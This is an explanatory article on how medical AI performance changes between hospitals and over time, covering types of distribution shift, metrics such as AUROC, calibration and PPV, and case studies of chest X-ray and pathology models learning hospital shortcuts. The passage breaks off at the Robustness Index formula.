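# How medical AI performance changes between hospitals and over time, and how to collect data that shows it

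## What changes between hospitals and years, and how the effect is measured

A medical AI model takes in data about a patient, such as an X-ray, a series of blood results or a doctor's note, and estimates, for example, the chance that the patient has pneumonia now or will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in the coming hours. Developers train a model by adjusting it until its estimates fit the known outcomes of past patients. Clinicians then use it on other patients, always at a later date and often at a different hospital. Distribution shift, or shift for short, is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Temporal shift is shift that arises because the data it is used on come from a later period.

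Shift often makes a model worse, and the clinician may see no sign of it. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, use the term "silent failures" for cases where a model keeps making predictions, without a warning, after the statistical assumptions behind them have stopped holding. The losses can be large. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 deep-learning algorithms for radiology in which 81% did worse on external data, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 on AUROC, a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

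### How a clinical dataset comes about

Clinicians keep records to look after patients, and datasets for AI are a by-product. *Possible Sources of Bias in Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data Use* (Verheij, Curcin and colleagues, 2018) follows general-practice data from the consultation to the researcher and lists 13 possible sources of bias along the way.

Patients differ between sites (a site is a hospital, a clinic or a whole hospital system) because each site serves its own neighbourhood and receives its own kinds of referral. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries. At specialist cancer centres, 26% of the patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. Mean age ranged from 43 to 56 across the nine largest centres. Researchers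 then narrow the group further, often by keeping only patients with enough data to analyse, which favours sicker patients. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care and found that those in a poor health class had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those in the healthiest class.

Medical practices also differ in what they choose to measure. Verheij and colleagues give blood pressure as an example. Because of different incentives, British general practices record it for almost the whole population, while Dutch practices have complete readings only for people with a chronic disease such as diabetes. A missing reading is therefore much more informative in one country than in the other. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) measured how informative test orders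 are, using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, whether the test was ordered was associated with survival three years later, regardless of the result. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did. A model can learn a good deal from these ordering habits, which vary from place to place. Changes in measurement technology also affect the data. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of newer, more sensitive assays for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. After a hospital adopts them, a detectable level no longer means what it did before.

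The recorded data also depend on the care team, the clinicians who produce the data at a site. In another ovarian-tumour study that Van Calster and colleagues recount, 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals assessed 2,407 patients. The recorded share of patients on hormonal therapy varied between roughly 0 and 20%, and the researchers attributed a fifth of the variability in that item to the clinician who did the assessment. They surveyed the clinicians and found that those with high rates had asked more thoroughly, and that the group did not agree on what hormonal therapy was.

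The label, the recorded outcome a model learns from, is no more reliable. Many projects take it from diagnosis codes. *Temporal relationship of computed and structured diagnoses in electronic health record data* reports that at one academic health system, 39.8% of patients whose blood pressure readings met a standard threshold for hypertension had no such diagnosis on record. A model trained on the codes would learn to treat these patients as not having hypertension. Expert labels also vary. Seven radiologists who checked 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia agreed unanimously on 52. Sepsis is even harder to label because it has several official definitions. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored one model on 198,494 patient encounters under three of them, and changing the definition alone substantially changed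 the model's measured performance.

All of this also changes over time within a single hospital. Finlayson and colleagues list as causes the switch from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international disease codes, routine software updates that redefine a variable without notice, and payment rules that led hospitals to document more sepsis. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) notes that clinicians recorded COVID-19 as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress until it received its own diagnosis code in April 2020.

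### Four ways the data can change

Let X stand for the inputs to a model and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 if the patient has the condition and Y = 0 if not. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the frequency of every combination of inputs and outcome. Shift, stated exactly, means that P(X,Y) in use differs from P(X,Y) in training. The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X) = P(Y) × P(X given Y)

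In the simple cases one factor changes and its partner does not.

**A change in P(X)**, or covariate shift, means that the mix of patients changes but the risk for patients with the same characteristics does not. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, imagines a model that uses age and diabetes to predict heart attacks and similar events over ten years. Developers build it in general practice and move it to a diabetes clinic. The mix of patients there is quite different, but a 60-year-old with diabetes should have the same risk in both places.

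**A change in P(Y)**, called label shift or prevalence shift, means that the disease becomes more or less common but still looks the same in patients who have it. This happens when a model that looks for strokes on brain scans moves from an ordinary hospital to a stroke centre. P(Y given X) must also change, because a faint shadow on a scan is more likely to mean a stroke in a place where half the patients have had one.

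**A change in P(Y given X)**, or concept shift, means that patients with the same features X have a different risk of outcome Y. Statins caused this shift for cardiovascular models, because people taking them had fewer heart attacks than older data implied for their age and blood pressure.

**A change in measurement or labelling** requires a distinction between the patient and the image, which the formula lacks. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) adds a variable Z for the patient's real anatomy, which the image X records imperfectly. In acquisition shift, Z stays the same but P(X given Z) changes, as when a model trained on images from a high-resolution research scanner is used in a clinic with ordinary scanners. In annotation shift, only the label changes, for instance because trainees do the labelling at one centre and senior radiologists do it at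 another. Labels also changed, on a much larger scale, when the Sepsis-2 criteria, based on signs of inflammation, were replaced by Sepsis-3, based on signs of failing organs.

Pure cases are the exception. Butler and colleagues consider mixtures of these changes more common than not in healthcare.

### Five measures, and what moves them

Most models return a number between 0 and 1, and the hospital picks a threshold above which the model raises an alert. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who trigger an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition who don't. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. All three measure discrimination, the model's ability to distinguish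 patients who have the condition from those who don't.

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, and it is what nurses experience when they answer alerts. Calibration is how closely predicted rates match observed rates. If a model is calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk have the outcome.

PPV depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition, and the dependence is strong:

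PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The share of a model's alerts that are correct depends on how common the condition is, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. For example, a model with sensitivity 0.60 and specificity 0.90 might be used at two hospitals with 10,000 patients each. At the first, where 2% of patients have the condition, it flags 120 of the 200 sick patients and wrongly flags 980 of the 9,800 others, so about 11% of its 1,100 alerts are correct. At the second, where the prevalence is 7%, it flags 420 of 700 sick patients and 930 of 9,300 others, so about 31% of its 1,350 alerts are correct. Staff at the first hospital therefore answer about eight false alarms for each true one, while staff at the second answer about two.

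The same move also worsens calibration. Suppose the model was perfectly calibrated at the hospital where 7% of patients have the disease and is then used at the one where 2% do. By Bayes' rule, every patient's odds of disease fall by the same factor, about 3.7, so a patient to whom the model still gives a 20% risk has a true risk of about 6%.

| What changes | Sensitivity, specificity, AUROC | Calibration | PPV |
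|---|---|---|---|
| P(Y) only | hold | fails | rises and falls with prevalence |
| P(X) only | usually move | holds if the model was right for every kind of patient | usually moves |
| P(Y given X) | may move; AUROC can roughly hold if all risks rise or fall together | fails | moves |
| Measurement or labelling | can all move | often fails | usually moves |

The top two rows are van Amsterdam's main result. Sensitivity uses only sick patients and specificity only well ones, so the ratio of sick to well affects neither of them, nor AUROC, which is built from both. Calibration concerns the outcome among patients with given inputs, so it doesn't depend on how common those inputs are, provided that the training data covered them all. Van Amsterdam ties this to the direction of cause and effect. A diagnostic model mostly works backwards, from symptoms to the disease that caused them, so a new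 mix of patients changes P(Y). A prognostic model works forwards, from present characteristics to a later event, so a new mix changes P(X). A diagnostic model should therefore keep its AUROC and lose its calibration at a new site, and a prognostic model should do the reverse.

Van Amsterdam checked this prediction against 1,170 external tests of 342 cardiovascular models. As predicted, the relative change in AUROC varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, by a factor of about eight. But only 16 of the tests concerned diagnostic models, and the data had no calibration figures, so the half of the prediction about calibration went unchecked. The ovarian study shows why the rule should not be taken too literally. Its models are diagnostic and prevalence differed greatly between centres, yet AUROC also differed, from 0.90 to 0.95 at cancer centres and from 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere.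 Disease in a referral centre often looks different from disease in a local clinic, and P(X given Y) then changes along with P(Y).

AUROC can also be lower at a new site without any fault in the model, because patients who resemble one another more are harder for any model to rank. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 on external data. Adjusting for the patients' characteristics raised it to 0.68, which suggests that about a third of the loss came from patients being more alike.

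When a model's performance declines over time, calibration is usually what worsens. EuroSCORE, for example, predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. AUROC, which measures discrimination, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, so monitoring it alone would have missed the problem. *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern more widely, with calibration worsening over time in all 11 studies that examined it and discrimination in 3 of 12. The review included only studies that tried to repair a temporal shift, so it probably overstates how often calibration drifts, but this selection is less likely to explain why calibration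 worsened more often than discrimination.

### Why one observed shift can need different remedies

EuroSCORE's error had more than one cause. Patients were older than before, and more of them had recently had a heart attack. This change in P(X) raised the predictions. Anaesthesia and surgery also improved, and this change in P(Y given X) reduced deaths. Better care may also have made surgeons willing to operate on riskier patients, in which case it partly caused the change in P(X).

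Butler and colleagues argue that statistics alone cannot resolve this, and open with an invented but realistic case. A sepsis model works well at the hospital that built it and badly at another. Investigators see that the distribution of inputs, P(X), differs between the two hospitals, and apply the standard correction, importance weighting. They weight each training patient by how common such patients are at the new hospital, then refit the model. This barely helps, because the two hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient.

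Reweighting patients cannot correct a device's measurement error. Suppose the second hospital's device reads blood oxygen two points too low, so a patient whose true value is 94 appears in the data as 92. Weighting gives more influence to the training patients at 92, but those patients really were at 92, and sicker. Calibrating the device, by adding two points to each reading, would correct the error.

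Differences in treatment policy can cause a similar error. In another of their examples, a model predicts severe dementia within two years, partly from whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. Where doctors prescribe donepezil only in advanced cases, a prescription is a sign of imminent decline. At a clinic that prescribes it at the first symptoms, the same model would predict severe dementia for patients who are only mildly ill.

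Correcting for the wrong kind of shift can be worse than not correcting at all. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, note that a new scanner and a new prevalence can change the distribution of a model's outputs in much the same way. If only the prevalence has changed, a simple correction of the output is enough, such as dividing the odds by 3.7 in the example above. The same correction may make calibration drastically worse if the scanner caused the change. Methods that make images from different scanners look alike fail when the change is in prevalence. Castro and colleagues see no clear statistical solution for annotation shift, and someone may have to relabel part of the data.

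Users of the causal approach need detailed knowledge of a hospital, such as which monitors it bought and when its prescribing policy changed. Butler and colleagues also concede that causal diagrams of real systems are often wrong or incomplete. Still, asking about these changes takes little effort, and people who already work at the site know much of the answer.

### Internal, external and temporal tests

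An internal test uses held-out data from the training sites, an external test uses data from other sites, and a temporal test uses data from a later period. Van Calster and colleagues count the temporal test as a form of external validation. Separating it from tests at other sites is useful because a model can perform well at new sites but get worse over time, or the reverse.

In the most common internal test, a random split, researchers shuffle one hospital's records, train the model on perhaps 70% of them and test it on the rest. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, object that researchers often call the two parts independent when both come from the same source. Shuffling gives the two parts the same P(X,Y), up to chance. They share scanners, referral rules, coding habits and care teams, and if the records run from 2015 to 2020,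 both parts include patients from every year. The test can show that a model has memorised its training patients, but it can't show how performance differs between sites or years, because the two parts don't differ in either.

Van Calster and colleagues discuss a hip-fracture detector that had an AUROC of 0.78 on a random split. When the researchers matched test patients with and without a fracture on age, sex, body mass index, recent falls and pain, the AUROC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched on hospital factors such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, it dropped to 0.52, barely above chance. Much of the detector's apparent skill had come from signs of how the hospital handles suspected fractures. These signs raised the AUROC on the random split because they worked equally well in the training and test data.

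Splitting data by date instead of at random reveals temporal shift, but Collins and colleagues advise against it while a model is still under development. A model trained on the older years reflects outdated care, and if it is trained on the newer years instead, only older data remain for testing. They prefer to develop the model on all the data and evaluate it later on new patients. For differences between sites, they recommend leave-one-site-out testing, in which each site in turn is the test set for a model trained on the others. A British model that predicts deterioration in COVID-19 patients was tested this way across nine regions, and its AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77.

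That is reassuring about those nine regions, but they shared a health service and a pandemic. By van Amsterdam's reasoning, when AUROC and calibration both hold steady, the most likely explanation is that the test sites hardly differed. A model of COVID-19 mortality was tested more stringently, in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. Its pooled AUROC was 0.77, much like the British figure, but the 95% prediction interval for a new cohort ran from 0.63 to 0.87. The number of deaths in a new cohort could be anywhere from about a quarter of what the model predicted to nearly double.

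## A pneumonia detector tested across three hospital systems

Until 2018, researchers who trained deep-learning models on X-rays tested them on held-out images from the same hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran what they believed was the first test of such a model on images from other hospitals. They gathered 158,323 frontal chest X-rays: 112,120 from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana.

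Zech and colleagues rebuilt CheXNet, a pneumonia detector that other researchers had trained and tested on NIH images. It is a convolutional network, which detects small patterns such as edges across an image and combines them, layer by layer, into larger ones. Their version used the DenseNet-121 design, with about seven million adjustable parameters. They started with a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and shrank each X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels. They trained it to recognise nine findings but analysed only pneumonia. At NIH and Mount Sinai, they used 70% of patients for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing, with no patient in more than one group, and they used the Indiana images only for external testing.

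The AUROCs for pneumonia were as follows.

| Training data | Test: NIH | Test: Mount Sinai | Test: both pooled | Test: Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained at NIH scored 0.750 there and 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the model trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH. The model trained on data from both scored 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana. All three drops were statistically significant. The single-hospital models showed no significant drop in Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. The NIH model's 95% confidence interval there was 0.644 to 0.807, so the test could easily have missed a drop as large as the one at Mount Sinai.

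### Why the pooled score was so high

The jointly trained model, in the bottom row of the table, scored 0.733 among NIH patients and 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients, about the same as the models trained at each hospital alone. Oddly, it scored 0.931 on the two groups together.

The explanation is that far more of the X-rays were labeled as showing pneumonia at Mount Sinai (34.2%) than at NIH (1.2%). AUROC is the share of sick-well patient pairs in which the sick patient is ranked higher. In nearly three quarters of the pairs in the pooled test set, the sick patient came from Mount Sinai and the well one from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all those pairs right without any information about the lungs. In about another quarter of the pairs, both patients came from the same hospital, and the rule is right half the time. Together, these pairs give an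 AUROC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

The same arithmetic accounts for the pooled AUROC of 0.931. A model would score about 0.93 if it ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image and ranked patients within each hospital as well as the jointly trained model did. Identifying the hospital is therefore enough to explain the whole increase, without any improvement in recognising pneumonia.

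Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital from the image, and it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have helped much, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in image processing or file compression could leave such traces throughout an image. Tissue slides also carry traces of the laboratory that prepared them.

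The hospital is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but is not itself a sign of the disease. Statisticians would call it a confounder because it is linked both to how the image looks and to how likely the patient is to have pneumonia.

Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they later reviewed images by hand.

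Other shortcuts come from medical care. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, used the clinical context available before each X-ray to estimate how likely the patient was to have a finding. When they matched or reweighted patients so that the context no longer predicted the finding, the chest X-ray models did worse, as the hip-fracture detector had.

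### What the engineered cohorts prove

A network may be able to recognise the hospital without the pneumonia model using this information. To test whether the model did use it, Zech and colleagues built five artificial cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. Every cohort had an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%, with equal rates in men and women. The cohorts differed only in how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. The researchers trained a model on each cohort, then tested it on held-out patients from the same cohort and on the Indiana images.

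| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Internal AUROC | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The internal AUROC rose as the difference in pneumonia prevalence between the pooled hospitals grew, whichever hospital had more pneumonia, but the AUROC at Indiana did not rise. This is strong evidence that such a difference can by itself inflate the internal AUROC, here by as much as 0.16.

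The evidence that pooling also made the models worse is weaker. All four unbalanced models did worse in Indiana than the balanced one, and scores fell as the imbalance grew. But with 39 positive cases, the confidence intervals for the balanced model (0.645 to 0.819) and the worst model (0.552 to 0.730) overlap. In the real data, where pneumonia was about 28 times as common at Mount Sinai as at NIH, the jointly trained model had the highest AUROC of the three in Indiana. The 0.931 was useless for predicting performance elsewhere, but the model that scored it may still have been the best one to use there.

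The study also can't show which differences between the hospitals caused the losses, because the hospitals differed in several ways at once. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all Indiana patients were outpatients. The images were also labelled differently. In Indiana, curators read the radiology reports and labelled the images by hand, while NIH used rule-based software. For Mount Sinai, the researchers trained a text classifier on 405 reports and counted an image as positive if the radiologist had explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. This looser definition therefore accounts for some of Mount Sinai's 34.2% pneumonia rate.

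Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues separated some of these causes in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* (2024). They trained a COVID-19 detector on 300 X-rays from one type of Fujifilm machine at one Spanish hospital, and kept the share of patients with COVID-19 at half in every dataset. At a second hospital with the same type of machine, AUROC fell by 0.098. On images from a Carestream machine at that hospital, which processes images differently, it fell by another 0.091. On a General Electric machine, whose detector also responds differently to radiation, it fell by a further 0.146, and the model did no better than chance. Each test set had only 94 images, so the exact size of each drop is uncertain, but both the hospital and the machine seem to matter even when prevalence is the same.

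### Adding a second hospital's data

When a model performs worse at a new hospital, a common response is to add that hospital's data to the training set. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When More is Less*, using four public collections of 100,000 to 243,000 images each: the NIH collection, CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital and PadChest from a Spanish hospital. For each pair of hospitals, they trained one DenseNet-121 on the first hospital's images and another on images from both, then tested both networks on held-out patients from each hospital. The 12 ordered pairs and nine labels gave 108 comparisons.

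They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among four groups of test patients, the sick and the well at each of two hospitals. A model that guesses the diagnosis from the hospital gets every patient in two of these groups wrong, even though its pooled AUROC may be excellent.

Adding images from the second hospital to the training data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%). This is surprising because the added images came from one of the two hospitals in the test, which made the training data more like the test data. When the researchers kept the total number of images fixed, the share rose to 51%, which suggests that some of the benefit of adding a second hospital comes from having more images.

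Compton and colleagues blame the hospital shortcut. Suppose a disease is more common at hospital A than at hospital B. A guess based on the hospital is right for sick patients at A and healthy patients at B, and wrong for everyone else. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose among the patients for whom this guess is right and fell among the others. Learning the real signs of disease shouldn't lower accuracy for either group. The shortcut was also easy to find, since a network could tell Boston and Stanford images from NIH and Spanish ones with 99.6% accuracy using only an 8 by 8 pixel patch from the middle of the image.

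Adding data from a second hospital almost always helped with cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) but seldom with pneumonia. An enlarged heart is easier to recognise, so the model may have less to gain from using the hospital as a clue. Results also tended to be worse the rarer the disease was in the added data relative to the original data. Adding the NIH images, where most of the diseases were relatively rare, worsened performance in 59% of cases.

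The 43% calls for caution because accuracy depends on the threshold, and the accuracies were very low, with a median worst-group accuracy of 0.16 for pneumonia. Adding a hospital with few cases tends to lower the predicted risk for everyone, so at a fixed threshold a model misses more sick patients even if it ranks them as well as before. Some of the harm may therefore come from the threshold, which a hospital could change without retraining the model. The pattern in the 37 cases suggests that the threshold doesn't explain all of the harm.

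Compton and colleagues tried to remedy this by balancing prevalence. They removed well patients from the hospital with the lower prevalence until the disease was equally common at both. In the 47 cases where adding a second hospital had hurt performance, balancing did better than plain pooling in 45, but better than the single hospital in only 33. Across all 108 comparisons, the number in which a second hospital hurt performance fell from 47 to 21. However, balancing discards data. Raising the prevalence of pneumonia in the NIH images from 1.3% to the 6.8% of the Boston images would mean removing about four fifths of the NIH images. This loss is probably why balancing reduced performance in 26 of the 61 cases where plain pooling had helped.

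Adding training images from another machine can lower performance even when prevalence is the same for both machines. When Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues replaced about a third of their training images with ones from the General Electric machine, AUROC on the original hospital's Fujifilm images fell by 0.05 to 0.08, although half the patients from each machine had COVID-19. Replacing half of the training images with ones from the second hospital's Fujifilm machine made no significant difference.

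Another approach is to remove information about the hospital from the model's internal features. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026) trained one network on unlabelled NIH and Stanford images while training a second to predict the hospital from the first network's features, and penalised the first whenever the second was right. A simple classifier could still identify the hospital with 85% accuracy, down from 99% but well above the 50% expected by chance. Pneumonia detection did not reliably improve. On images from a radiology competition, average AUROC fell from 0.780 to 0.724 and varied much more between training runs. These images were hardly from a new hospital, since the competition's organisers had taken them from the NIH collection and relabelled them, and the study used only three runs.

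### Chest X-ray models at new hospitals in 2025 and 2026

Several recent models keep their ranking ability at new hospitals better than the 2018 detector did. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) trained models on the Boston images and tested them on seven labels at NIH and Stanford. With high-resolution images, AUROC was only 0.009 to 0.027 lower than in the internal test. Some models started from DINOv3, a foundation model (a large model trained on broad unlabelled data and adapted to particular tasks). Others started from ImageNet, as the 2018 detector did. Starting from DINOv3 gave a higher AUROC in both the internal and external tests, but AUROC fell by about the same amount between them with either starting point.

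An even larger project found good transfer within one country. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial model developed on 874,858 X-rays from one Bangkok hospital. Its mean AUROC over nine conditions was 0.994 at that hospital and 0.970 at 13 other Thai hospitals. This is an excellent result, though the team included the company's own staff. But the drop is larger than it looks, because the share of sick-well pairs that the model ranked in the wrong order rose fivefold, from 0.6% to 3%.

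Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They trained seven network designs on each of the four collections that Compton and colleagues used, and tested each network on the other three. Many external AUROCs were close to 0.5. Of the seven networks trained on Boston images, five scored between 0.49 and 0.52 at Stanford. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' models, trained on the same Boston collection, scored about 0.80 there. Differences between hospitals alone are unlikely to explain the low scores, because two closely related designs, both trained on the Boston images, scored 0.860 and 0.485 on the Spanish images. Unstable training or a mismatch in how the images were prepared seems more likely, and Rafferty and Rajan used one random seed throughout.

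Chance can also distort less extreme results. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, investigated a Chicago COVID-19 model that scored 0.76 on its own test patients and 0.67 on a newer group from the same institution. They retrained the model on 200 resamplings of the training data. The average scores were 0.71 and 0.66, so nearly half of the apparent loss came from a lucky first split.

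A model can rank X-rays well at a new hospital and still miss almost every case of a condition. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks at NIH and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. At Stanford, the mean AUROC of their DenseNet-121 fell from 0.857 to 0.824. But with the thresholds chosen at NIH, its sensitivity for oedema, fluid in the lungs, fell from 42% to under 1%. It flagged one of the 121 Stanford X-rays that showed oedema, even though its AUROC for oedema was above 0.82. Sensitivity rose for other findings. As with EuroSCORE, the problem would not have been visible from AUROC alone.

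In Hanoi, the same network's mean AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.893. Chapagai and colleagues suggest cleaner labels as a likely reason, since five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, while software had extracted the NIH labels from reports. Zech and colleagues had anticipated that a model could score higher at an outside hospital for this reason. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) also urges caution in comparing results on its Spanish and NIH test sets, because the organisers had enriched the small NIH set with selected cases.

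Heatmaps don't solve the problem. These coloured overlays mark the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction, and are meant to help a doctor notice when a model relies on the wrong place. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly the heatmaps concentrated on the chest and used this to predict which of the model's answers were wrong. Adding this measure to the model's own confidence raised the AUROC for detecting errors by at most 0.011, and it made detection worse for the DenseNet-121 in Hanoi.

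Shortcuts persist in foundation models. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) compared 153 pairs of models on 2,500 chest X-rays. The collection an image came from explained 48% of the variation in how well the models agreed about it, while the 14 medical findings explained 10%. This shows that an image's source still strongly affects these models, but not that it leads to wrong diagnoses. *RoentMod* (2025) gives more direct evidence. It used an image generator to add a single disease to X-rays without any findings, and every model tested changed its predictions for other diseases too. In Ark+, a chest X-ray foundation model, adding a lung mass raised the predicted probability of every other finding.

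Doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a chest tube. Zech and colleagues also warned that a model might learn to detect the tube and then miss patients who had not yet been treated. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a finetuned Ark+ had a classification score of 0.92 on images with a chest tube and 0.59 on images without one. RAD-DINO, another foundation model, scored 0.94 and 0.38. Some scores rise automatically when more of the patients have the disease, which could account for part of these gaps. A model that works mainly after treatment has begun is of little use in an emergency department. Testing it at more hospitals may not expose the fault, because hospitals everywhere treat a collapsed lung with a tube.

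Foundation models also make it harder to know which hospitals count as unseen. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) tested models for tuberculosis screening. A conventional network was nearly perfect on held-out images from its source dataset but much worse on two outside cohorts, so external tests are still necessary. But one of the foundation models, CheXficient, had been developed using the Hanoi collection, so a test on those images could not count as external. The available documentation didn't show whether the other foundation models had been exposed to the test images before.

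## Tissue slides from different laboratories

Laboratories prepare tissue slides in several steps, and each can leave a trace in the image a model receives. Staff fix the tissue in a preservative, usually formalin, set it in wax and cut it into very thin sections. They then stain the sections, most often with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most other structures pink. A scanner converts the glass slide into a digital image. Laboratories differ in fixing times, section thickness and dyes, and scanners differ in optics and colour processing. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) lists tissue processing, staining reagents and scanning equipment as sources of variation that have nothing to do with disease but affect deep-learning models. Together, these differences give a hospital's slides a recognisable pattern, which a model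 can use as a shortcut, as the pneumonia detectors did with X-rays.

### A test on an unseen hospital

CAMELYON17 is a collection of 1,000 slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals. Pathologists outlined the tumour on 50 of them, ten from each hospital. *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for distribution shift, turned these 50 slides into a test on an unseen hospital. It divided them into about 456,000 patches, each 96 pixels square, and labelled each by whether its central region contained tumour. Models train on patches from three hospitals. Researchers use the fourth hospital to choose between versions of a model and the fifth for the final test. Half of the patches in both the training set and the test set contain tumour, so, unlike with X-rays, a difference in prevalence can't explain a loss of accuracy.

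The loss of accuracy at new hospitals was originally large. Wizwand's *Tumor detection on CAMELYON17-WILDS (test)*, a web page of published scores, lists an accuracy of 70.3% for plain training at the test hospital, where guessing would give 50%. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reran this baseline and got 96.6% on held-out patches from the three training hospitals, 78.7% at the fourth hospital and 67.3% at the fifth.

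The change of hospital may not account for all of this gap. As *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) explains, the held-out patches from the training hospitals come from the same 30 slides as the training patches. The 96.6% therefore doesn't show how well the model would do on a new patient, even at a training hospital. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) measured the effect of a new slide within a single hospital, using seven foundation models to grade prostate cancer on nine slides from nine patients. Accuracy was 20 to 27 percentage points lower on slides left out of training than on unseen patches from training slides.

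The WILDS test is now close to solved. The best accuracy on the first Wizwand page had risen to 91.4% by 2022. On Wizwand's *Tile-level classification on WILDS (test)*, a simple classifier reaches 97.1% with features from Phikon, a pathology foundation model, and 93.4% with features learned from natural images. But the test hospital contributed only ten slides, so even 97% is weak evidence of how well a model would do at a sixth hospital.

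### The Robustness Index

A pathology foundation model turns a small tile of a slide into several hundred to a few thousand numbers called features. Researchers then train small classifiers on these features for tasks such as tumour detection. The features act as coordinates, so tiles that the model treats as similar lie close together. If tiles lie close together because they come from the same hospital, a classifier can easily learn patterns specific to that hospital.

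de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, proposed a measure of this, the Robustness Index. For every tile, they found the k nearest other tiles, with k = 50, and counted how many showed the same class of tissue and how many came from the same medical centre:

R = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(yⱼ = yᵢ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(cⱼ = cᵢ)

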